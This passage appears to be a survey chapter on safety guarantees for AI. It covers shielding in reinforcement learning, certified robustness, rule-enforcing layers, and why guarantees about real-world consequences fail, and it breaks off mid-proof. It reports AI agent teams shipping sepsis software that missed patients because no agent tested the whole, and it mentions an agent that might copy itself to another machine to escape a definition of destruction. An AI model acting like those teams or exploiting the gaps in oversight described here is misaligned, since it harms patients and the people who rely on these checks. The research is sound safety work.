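In some environments every policy carries some risk, so no state is secure and the theorem about perfect filters doesn't apply. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that instead guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a chosen number *p*. This is still a hard guarantee, but it only bounds a probability, so any particular agent may still reach an unsafe state.

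Their software first calculates, for each state, an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as cautiously as possible. The shield then gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at *p*. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be lower than that state's risk bound.

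An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so the agent can enter one only with a budget of 1. If the agent entered one with probability greater than *p*, its average budget would exceed *p*, which the first condition rules out.

Suppose *p* is 5% in the example with two routes. A simple shield that compares each action's risk with 5% would block the short route, whose risk is 10%. With a risk budget, the agent can toss a coin. On heads it takes the short route with a budget of 10%, and on tails it takes the long route with a budget of 0. The average budget is 5%, and the expected return is 12.1, halfway between 13.2 and 11.

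| Shield | Expected return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 10% |
| Risk budget of 5% | 12.1 | 5% |
| Perfect filter | 11 | 0% |
| Model wrongly marks both routes unsafe | 0 | 0% |

No policy with a risk of at most 5% can earn more than 12.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove more generally that if the software has the exact minimum risk of each state, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that respect the limit. If it has slightly pessimistic estimates instead, the return approaches this optimum as the estimates improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below *p*. The method requires knowledge of every probability that affects safety, but the agent can learn the rewards itself.

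### Effects on learning

A shield can make learning faster, because the agent doesn't waste attempts on disastrous actions. Agents with shields learned faster in most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, including the water tank, though agents without a shield eventually found an equally good schedule there. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield that managed a submarine's oxygen made no difference to the score. In Oh and colleagues' circling task, the agent with the simulating filter learned substantially faster than the others and ended with a higher return. The filter prevented the many crashes that high speed near a wall causes.

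Some agents succeed only with a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to reach a goal on a grid patrolled by an adversary. The agent without a shield never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low, while the agent with a shield designed for the adversary's worst-case movements soon learned to reach the goal. Computing the shield had solved the hard part of the problem in advance, so some of this gain came from information about the environment that the unshielded agent didn't have.

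Shields slow learning when the obvious path is forbidden. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tests, the shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, but it was much slower in two "bridge crossing" worlds. There, the unshielded agent learned almost at once to walk straight to the goal beside lava, while the shielded agent had to find the bridge or the way around. The shielded agent still reached nearly the maximum reward within 100,000 steps.

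An agent's performance also depends on how the shield corrects it. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only one version of the agent found the best path. It proposed up to three actions in order of preference, the shield selected the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the proposals the shield rejected.

### Large environments

Computing the winning region requires considering every state of the model, and the number of states grows quickly. In Pac-Man, each coin doubles the number of states, since the coin may be present or eaten. Coins don't affect safety, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left them out of the shield's model and kept only what matters for avoiding the ghost. The model still had more than 100,000 states, which their method could handle.

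Pranger and Könighofer think shields have seen little use partly because few people who train agents know how to write such simplified models, and partly because the tools didn't connect to standard training software. Their own tool connects to that software and writes the models automatically for a family of grid worlds. It still lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small environments.

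Shields are harder to build for robots. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method for continuous systems doesn't scale beyond six dimensions, and their simulated car has at least 40 sensor readings. Their neural network scales to this size but loses the guarantee. The filter that simulates a stop keeps the guarantee by checking one plan at a time instead of mapping out all the safe states, much as the decision module for the F-16s does. However, it may reject safe actions if its stopping maneuver is clumsy.

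### Agents that cannot see everything

An agent often can't tell which state it is in. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) handles this with a shield that tracks every state consistent with what the agent has observed so far, and allows an action only if it is safe from all of them. If a robot in fog can't tell whether it is at the edge of a cliff or one step back, the shield forbids a step forward even when the robot is actually one step back. The same safety rule therefore allows an agent fewer actions when its sensors are poor.

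They also make the shield much harder to compute. An environment with *n* states has 2^*n* − 1 possible sets of states. The computation took about 10 minutes for a maze with 101 states and an hour and three quarters for one with 257. For one with 401, it hadn't finished after 100,000 seconds (nearly 28 hours). Carr and colleagues cut the time for this maze to 27 minutes by splitting it into quarters, computing a shield for each and allowing only actions that all of them accepted.

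According to the paper, splitting makes it possible to shield environments two orders of magnitude larger. The gain looks smaller in the cases where the paper gives the full number of states. Among these, the largest environment that the undivided method finished had 10,368 states, and the largest finished with splitting had 49,235.

Across their four kinds of task, agents with a shield were both safer and more successful.

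| Agent | Violations while learning | Violations afterward | Successful runs afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Several smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 95% |

During training, agents with no shield succeeded in 25% of runs, those with several smaller shields in 75%, and those with one shield in 90%. Rewards were rare in these tasks, and an agent that avoids traps survives long enough to find a reward.

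### Shields that learn their model

Designers who don't know the environment's probabilities can estimate them from data. The simplest approach is to treat the observed frequencies as exact. Suppose the short route carries a 10% risk of falling on each trip. An agent that takes it 20 times in a simulator still has about a 12% chance of never falling. If that happens, the estimated risk is zero and the shield allows the route.

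*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that very probably contains the true value, and builds the shield for the worst case within the intervals. After 20 trips along the short route without a fall, the 95% interval for the risk runs from 0 to about 17%, so a shield with a limit of 5% blocks that route. Twenty safe trips along the long route give the same interval, so the shield blocks that route too and the agent earns 0. After 72 trips along the long route without a fall, the upper end of the interval drops below 5%, so the shield allows the route and the agent can earn 11.

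In the experiments, the software sometimes couldn't build any shield that met the required limit when it had too few samples. With somewhat more samples, the agents were safe but earned less reward than they could have. With many samples, they earned nearly as much as agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields were built from observed frequencies often earned more at first, but those shields frequently failed to meet the safety limit.

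No amount of data showing only safe transitions can prove that an unsafe one is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designers already know which transitions can occur, or that no possible transition has a probability below some known minimum. Even then, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, 95% in their tests, because the data may be unrepresentative. Testing a shield on the data used to build it would make it look safer than it is, so the method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) accepts a new shield only after it passes a test on fresh data.

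Collecting the data is a problem if no simulator exists. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent learn the probabilities while it works, and they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first almost every action looks too risky, and a strict shield would stop the agent from trying the actions whose risk it needs to measure. They therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including forbidden ones, on 5% of its steps, which gives up the hard guarantee during training.

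Not knowing the probabilities can reduce an agent's reward as much as the rule does. In another environment, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield that learns the probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

The first drop, of about 10 points, results from obeying the rule. The second, of nearly 12, comes from having to learn the probabilities along the way, and better data could reduce it.

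Caution during learning doesn't always make the final policy safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the cautious shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, because the other routes were rated riskier only for lack of data. A shield that estimated the risk of unexplored actions optimistically sometimes led to a safer route.

### Where the guarantee stops

A shield's output guarantee is that the agent takes only actions on the shield's list, and this holds however the world behaves. The claim that the tank never overflows is a consequence guarantee. It is proven for the model and holds for the real tank only as long as the tank behaves like the model. If the inlet pipe can deliver 3 liters a second, opening the valve at a level of 93 may bring in 9 liters before the agent is allowed to close it. The tank would then overflow even though the proof is correct,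 because the proof doesn't cover a pipe that fast.

The shield also depends on correct information about the present. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user writes a function that translates the agent's observations into a state of the model. If a sensor sticks at 50 liters, the shield will allow any action that is safe at 50 liters, even if the actual amount is different.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if an observation contradicts the model, the shield allows every action from then on, because the calculation counts any such contradiction as a win for the agent. Designers could add an emergency response, such as closing the valve and sounding an alarm, but they would need a different model to prove that it works.

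They can also make the model broader from the start. If the model allows for an inflow of 3 liters a second, the shield forbids opening the valve above 90 liters instead of 93, and the guarantee covers more tanks. This restricts the agent unnecessarily if its own pipe never delivers more than 1 liter a second, because opening the valve at 96 liters would then be safe. Engineers can measure a pipe and keep the model narrow, but it is much harder to set such limits on how other drivers on a street will behave. If the model allowed inflow of any size, even through a closed valve, no state would be safe and no shield could be built.

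## Guarantees proved of a neural network

The methods described so far check or correct a model's output without changing the model. They cannot stop a camera system from reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign after someone has altered the picture by amounts too small to see. "Speed limit" is a valid label, so an output checker would accept it. A guarantee against this mistake requires a proof about the function the network has learned, and training a network so that the proof succeeds usually makes it less accurate.

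### Certified robustness

A network is certifiably robust at an input if there is a proof that no change to that input within a set size limit alters the predicted class. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses the most common measure of size, the largest change to any single pixel value. If the limit is ε, the network must score the same class highest for every picture whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's.

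Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε at 2/255 or 8/255. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker may change each value by up to 2 or 8 steps. Even the smaller limit allows about 10^2147 versions of each photograph, too many to test one by one.

A robustness certificate does not show that the label is right, because a network that labels every picture "frog" is certifiably robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness. If a tenth of the test pictures were frogs, the network that always answers "frog" would have a certified accuracy of 10%.

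### Interval bounds

Proving robustness takes the least computation with interval bound propagation. The verifier replaces each input value with the range of values it could take, then calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the final score.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, and an attacker may change each by up to 1. Neuron A computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and neuron B computes *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each neuron outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is A + B − 2.5, and the label is "stop sign" if the score is positive. Without an attack, A is 4, B is 2 and the score is 3.5.

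1. *x*₁ lies between 2 and 4, and *x*₂ between 0 and 2.
2. A therefore lies between 2 + 0 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6.
3. B lies between 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 0 = 4.
4. The score lies between 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 6 + 4 − 2.5 = 7.5.

The lower bound is negative, so the verifier does not certify the network. But the network is robust, because A + B always equals 2*x*₁ here and the true score never falls below 1.5. The bound is too low because step 4 added the lowest value of A, which requires *x*₂ to be 0, to the lowest value of B, which requires *x*₂ to be 2.

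Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, and they become looser as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds in parts of several networks. This shifted the final bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

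The CROWN method gets tighter bounds by expressing them as formulas in the original inputs, which would reveal the 2*x*₁ in this example. A complete verifier splits the problem into cases. If it treats *x*₂ from 0 to 1 and *x*₂ from 1 to 2 separately, interval bounds give a lowest score of 0.5 in both cases, which proves robustness. Verifying a large network can take an enormous number of splits, so verifiers usually run with a time limit.

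### Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

Randomised smoothing avoids tracing the network's arithmetic. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many copies of a picture with random noise added and return the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives this label with probability *p*, the label provably stays the same for every change to the picture shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a real network, so the software estimates it, which makes the certificate statistical. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, uses 10,000 noisy copies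 with σ = 0.25 to compute a lower bound on *p* that has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too high. A bound of 0.9 certifies the label for changes shorter than 0.32, and the classifier abstains if the bound is below 0.5. More samples can make a false certificate rarer but never impossible, and they take time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names slowness as the method's main weakness.

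Designers can also build a network that takes little computation to certify. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if changing its input by some length never changes its output by more than *K* times that length. Suppose *K* is 1 and the sign of the network's score decides a yes-or-no answer. If the score is 0.3, no input change shorter than 0.3 can flip the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, points out that the certificate takes no more computation than running the network once.

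It is hard to find a *K* small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid *K*, but usually one far larger than necessary. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds its network from operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations and absolute values, so that *K* is 1 by design.

### What certification costs

Verifiers can certify very little about most networks unless the networks were trained with verification in mind. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training picture and trains the network on the altered picture, which aims to make the network robust but doesn't prove that it is. Certified training also uses bounds, such as the interval bounds above, so the network learns weights that make those bounds tight.

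De Palma (2026) combined the two in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. He first trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a student of the same seven-layer design to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping the student's bounds tight. The table compares them on CIFAR-10. The third column gives the share of pictures the network still labelled correctly under a standard set of attacks, and the last column covers the first 500 test pictures.

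| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ε = 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, ε = 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student, ε = 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Teacher, ε = 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |

At 2/255, certification lowers the student's ordinary accuracy to nearly 7 points below the teacher's. The gap is larger when the student is compared with networks trained only for accuracy, which have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, though those networks are larger. At 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy is 23 points below the teacher's, and it mislabels almost half of the unaltered pictures.

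Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of pictures a network handles robustly, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For the teacher at 2/255, the true share is between 1.2% and 73.3%. It may well be close to the upper bound, but a system that answered only when it had a certificate would correctly classify about one picture in 80 and decline nearly all the others. The student is slightly less resistant to known attacks than its teacher, so most of the ordinary accuracy it loses goes toward making its robustness provable rather than increasing it.

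At 8/255 a better verifier would hardly help the student, because the proofs already cover nearly every picture that survives the attacks. De Palma's training method may help explain why the loss is so much larger at this size. It blends the network's scores on an attacked picture with interval bounds, which have a weight of 1% at the smaller size and 50% at 8/255.

Kaulen and colleagues obtained similar results by tuning older methods more carefully. At 2/255, their best network by certified accuracy had 64.5% certified and 79.9% ordinary accuracy. Another had 64.1% certified and 82.0% ordinary accuracy. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate pictures instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

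### Is the loss inherent?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data no classifier can be both as accurate and as robust as possible. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical version of this result. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each averaging 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1.

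A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse the average's sign, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

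No classifier can avoid this. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an untouched example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the attacked example correctly must therefore mislabel the untouched one. Untouched examples with a wrong strong feature are one-ninth as common as those with a right one, so a classifier that errs on 1% of untouched examples can be right on at most 9% of attacked ones.

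This settles the question for data of that kind, but Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real photographs are different. In several standard image sets, they found that pictures of different classes lie further apart than twice the usual attack size. An attacker therefore cannot make a picture of one class equally close to another, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate on those pictures must exist. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods. Such a classifier may not be learnable from a limited number of examples, but human vision suggests that robustness and accuracy are compatible, since people recognise these photographs well and cannot see a change of two brightness steps.

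Later results also support Yang's side, at least for small changes. At 2/255, De Palma's method raised both ordinary and certified accuracy, by about 1.8 and 0.9 points over the same training without a teacher. Hu and colleagues measured changes by total length and used a limit of 36/255. (Their results can't be compared with the table, because changing every value by 2/255 adds up to a length of 111/255.) Adding artificially generated training pictures raised their network's ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. Doubling the network's size then raised them to 92.7% and 81.7%. If the earlier losses had been inherent in the data, neither the added pictures nor the larger network could have recovered them.

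The case is weaker for larger changes. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at 8/255 had stalled, with methods several years old still competitive. De Palma suspects that the usual kind of network is fundamentally limited at that size, because SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz design, has reached 40.4% certified accuracy there with about the same ordinary accuracy as his student network. Some losses of accuracy also come from the particular proof method. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several papers that find an inherent trade-off for smoothed classifiers, which is plausible because noise hides fine detail.

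### Layers that enforce a rule

Other guarantees about a network have much smaller drawbacks. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a fixed final layer that moves any forbidden output to the edge of the permitted region. In the paper's smallest example, a network turns a number *x* into two outputs, and the first must be at least *x* times the second. When *x* is 1, the network produces 3 and 5, which breaks the rule, so the layer changes both to 4.

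The layer handles rules that set lower and upper limits on weighted sums of the outputs. If *y* is the list of outputs, the rules are *b*ₗ ≤ A*y* ≤ *b*ᵤ, where the weights A and both limits may depend on the input. The corrected output is

*y* + A⁺[ReLU(*b*ₗ − A*y*) − ReLU(A*y* − *b*ᵤ)]

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the bracket contains the amount by which each sum breaks its limit. A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts these amounts into the change in *y* that brings those sums exactly to their limits and leaves the others unchanged.

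Min and Azizan prove that networks with this layer can approximate any function that obeys the rules, as closely as anyone likes, under these conditions:

- For every input, at least one output satisfies all the rules.
- The rows of A are linearly independent, so there are at most as many weighted sums as outputs.
- The inputs come from a closed and bounded set, and A varies continuously with the input.
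- The networks could approximate the function without the layer.

The proof works because the target function obeys the rules. An output close to the target can break a rule only slightly, so the correction is small, and the corrected output approaches the target as the uncorrected output does. A second theorem covers any convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), but the layer then has to solve an optimisation problem for each input.

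Like other approximation theorems, these show that a suitable network exists, but not how large it must be or whether training will find it. But the experiments are encouraging. In one, a network learned a curve from 50 points, with rules that kept its output out of certain regions. The layer cut the network's mean squared error from 1.85 to 0.16, because the rules also held where there were no training points.

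In another experiment, a simulated vehicle had to steer around two obstacles under rules set by control barrier functions, with lower scores indicating better performance. An ordinary network scored 422 but broke the rules badly. A network penalized for violations during training scored 480 and still broke them slightly. With the layer, the score was 519 with no violations, compared with 948 for a conventional filter that corrected a controller designed without regard to the obstacles. In this experiment, the guarantee reduced performance much less when the network could learn with the rule in place.

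The trade-off differs because the layer needs to look at only one output at a time. It can correct 3 and 5 without using the weights that produced them, just as a mask can remove a token. Robustness is a rule about how outputs compare, like the rule that an assistant's messages must not depend on the salaries. The label "speed limit" violates robustness only if a nearly identical picture gets a different label. A verifier therefore has to account for every nearby picture at once, and the labels the network gives them depend on all its learned weights.

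### How large a network can be

Networks certified by design now have up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt network reached an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a limit of 36/255. Ordinary networks score well above 80%. But the share of right answers that have a certificate has not fallen as networks have grown. When Hu and colleagues widened the network fourfold, in tests with 400 of the classes and a limit of 1, ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, so this share stayed at 57 to 58%.

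Less can be proved about networks that were not designed for certification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Their benchmarks include VGG-16, an image network from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, and a vision transformer. They also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the running network rounds its results, so a proof may not hold for the running network when a score is extremely close to the boundary.

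Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 on each of two, to compute bounds for a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a much smaller network with more layers can have bounds too loose to prove anything.

Guarantees are even harder to prove for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier without information about the model's internals may have to try every possible text, which is infeasible even for short texts. Lipschitz bounds suit these models poorly, because they prevent attention, the mechanism that selects relevant earlier tokens, from selecting sharply. It is also unclear what such a proof should establish, because adding the word "not" to a request often should change the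 answer, whereas a change of two brightness steps should never change a photograph's label.

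## Why guarantees about consequences fail

Masks, permission rules, checked proofs and robustness certificates all guarantee something about a system's output. But people usually want a guarantee because they care about what happens after someone uses the output. Guarantees about these consequences fail for several unrelated reasons, most of which would remain even if computers were infinitely fast.

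### Five properties of one email

Suppose Alice is a financial adviser, and her assistant sends this email to her client Dan: "The fund's fact sheet reports 'an average return of 6% a year since 2016'. It will beat your savings account, so I suggest moving $20,000 into it." Designers might want to guarantee any of five properties of this email.

| Property | What a checker has to know | Where the facts are |
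|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The rules for a well-formed email | In the checker |
| Permitted recipient | Alice's clients and their addresses | In the company's records |
| Accurate quotation | The text of the fact sheet | In a stored copy |
| True content | What the fund has earned, and what it and the savings account will earn | In the fund's accounts and in the future |
| No harm to Dan | His debts, his plans, how he will react, and what would have happened without the email | In Dan's life and in the future |

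Software can check the format, the recipient and the quotation using only data on the company's computers. To check the quotation, it searches the stored fact sheet for the quoted words. But even an exact quotation can mislead Dan, because the next sentence of the fact sheet may explain that 6% is the figure before fees.

Truth is harder to guarantee because the checker has nothing to compare some of the email's claims with. It can compare the 6% figure with the fund's audited accounts, but that guarantees only that the email agrees with the accounts. No record the company could store would establish that the fund will beat a savings account next year.

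Harm depends on facts about Dan. He may have credit card debt at 20% interest, which he should repay first. He may need the $20,000 in the spring for a deposit on a house. He may misread the email and move $200,000.

Designers can replace a property they can't check with one they can. For example, they could require every factual sentence to be a quotation from an approved document. That would be a hard guarantee, but the assistant couldn't offer any analysis of its own, and a user could still lose money by acting on accurate quotations.

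### A proof about a model of the world

As with the water tank shield, any proof about effects holds only if the world behaves as the model assumes. Software can check every step of the proof, but testing that assumption requires observation.

Suppose the fund has never fallen by more than 30% in a year, and the designers build that limit into their model. If they let the assistant recommend putting at most a third of a client's savings into the fund, they can prove that the fund never costs a client more than a tenth of his savings in a year. But if Dan puts in a third of his savings and the fund falls by 60%, he loses a fifth of them, even though the proof contains no mistake. The designers could instead allow for a total loss, but to keep the same promise they would have to limit the recommendation to a tenth of his savings. They would still be assuming that the rest is safe in the bank.

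Even a correct model of a system may not let us predict what the system will do. In "You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball", AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces, and nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than that. We can still prove that the ball stays inside the walls. Chaos rules out only guarantees that depend on the ball's exact path, but many of the consequences people care about depend on similar details.

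A system could also learn its model from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories about the world and gives each a weight that rises when the theory predicts the data well. To judge a proposed action, software multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory. It picks the theory with the largest product and treats that theory's probability of harm as an upper limit on the real risk.

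| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 10% | 0.020 |
| C | 0.1 | 15% | 0.015 |

The software picks B and reports a risk of at most 10%. This limit is correct if A or B is true, but if C is true, the risk is 15%. More data solves the problem because the true theory eventually gets the largest weight. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts a higher risk than the true one, so the limit holds.

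Bengio and colleagues prove that this point always comes when the observations are independent, but they don't show how to tell when it has come. When the observations depend on one another, the limits hold only with some probability. All the results require the true theory to be on the list. If no theory on the list describes the kind of financial crisis that comes next, the reported limit may be wrong no matter how much data the system has collected.

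### Harm has no agreed definition

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no variable and leave its definition to others, citing two frameworks for measuring it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Suppose Dan follows the advice in the email and the fund loses 5%. He has $1,000 less than before, so in one sense the email harmed him. But if he would otherwise have bought shares that lost 10%, the email saved him $1,000. And if the email had clearly warned him about the risk, some people would say that he took a fair gamble and nobody harmed him.

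Programmers can repair a faulty specification of sorting because people agree on what a sorted list is. There is no such agreement about harm.

Even "destroyed" is hard to define for an AI agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider calling an agent destroyed if it never receives any reward again, but they object that such an agent may have arranged for a copy of itself to continue on another machine.

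Designers can choose a definition anyway and prove that the system meets it, but the guarantee is useful only to people who accept that definition.

### The same email to two clients

Suppose the assistant sends the same advice to another client, Erin. Dan won't need the money for 30 years, but Erin needs hers in six months and can't wait for the fund to recover if it falls. A checker that examines only the text must treat the two emails alike, so if it has to guarantee that nobody is harmed, it must block both.

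If the advice suits 95 of Alice's 100 clients, such a checker blocks 95 good emails to stop five bad ones. Better software can't avoid blocking the good emails, because they are identical to the bad ones.

If the checker had a record of each client's plans, it could approve the email to Dan and block the one to Erin. But Erin may not have told anyone that she is about to buy a house. In other cases the reader has a reason to lie. A burglar who asks how to open a lock without a key can claim to be a locksmith, and the explanation would help either of them equally.

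### Guarantees for one agent and for many

Some guarantees carry over from single agents to groups, but guarantees about totals and combinations don't. If none of ten assistants ever emails an outsider, the group never does either. But ten assistants that each obey a spending limit of $100 can still overspend a shared budget of $500. Similarly, if ten thousand assistants advise their clients to sell the same small fund on the same morning, the price may collapse, even though each email would have been sound advice on its own. A check on the shared budget solves the first problem because someone can count the money in one place, but nobody can check every adviser's emails together.

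*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates a group effect. Agents in groups of nine each decided whether to request a shared resource. The agents in a group all saw the same number in their prompts in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently among 24 groups.

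With a model called Sol, agents made almost the same number of requests in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of a possible 216. Yet nine of the groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, while none of the groups with a common number did. Agents that see the same number probably tend to make the same choice, so too many or too few request the resource. A checker that examined each prompt and request separately would have found almost no difference between the two conditions.

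Teams of AI agents can also be less safe than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, and they knew that a missed case was fatal. The two goals conflict because catching 95% of the cases in the test costs at least $1,445 per patient.

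A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, built software that caught fewer cases than a single agent's software, by an average of 59 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on another task.

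In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, each programmer was responsible for one module, and often nobody tested the assembled software. On the sepsis task, 84% of the gap was statistically explained by whether any agent tested the assembled software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the recommender. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The tests covered only Claude models and measured tendencies, not hard guarantees. But guaranteeing each module separately would leave the same problem, because every module can meet its own specification while the assembled software misses patients, if no module's specification covers that.

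Agents that serve different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one task, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents never did anything.

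In another task, the agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. The team agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it often placed the order before the message arrived.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a hard output rule that blocked the ordering tool from completing an order until the agent had read all its messages. They reran orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. The teams honored the request in 45.5% of reruns without the rule and 73.1% with it. The rule made teams much more likely to honor the request, but it could only guarantee that the agent had read it.

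### Agents that have to try everything

Learning from experience which actions are dangerous might help an agent avoid some of these problems, but it cannot rule out a permanent mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic obstacle the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. However intelligent the agent is, it cannot guarantee that it will choose correctly.

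Cohen and colleagues prove a more surprising result, in which the agent's generality itself leads to disaster. Their agent acts forever, without anyone resetting it, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The theorem uses these conditions:

- *Generality.* In every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best that is achievable from its current position. This is called strong asymptotic optimality.
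- *No Heaven.* In the agent's actual environment, which a program can also compute, expected future reward never approaches the maximum.
- *Recurring danger.* Some fixed plan can cause a particular event, such as the agent's destruction. Recognizable opportunities to carry out the plan keep arising, and each time it has at least some fixed probability of causing the event.

Under these conditions, the event happens with probability 1. The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the dangerous plan is to press a red button.

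1. Assume that the agent presses the button five times, survives, and never presses it again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. A program can compute this environment too.
3. Since the agent never presses the button a sixth time, it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way.
4. In the second environment, the agent could always get the maximum reward by pressing the button once more, but it keeps getting less. It therefore fails the generality condition.
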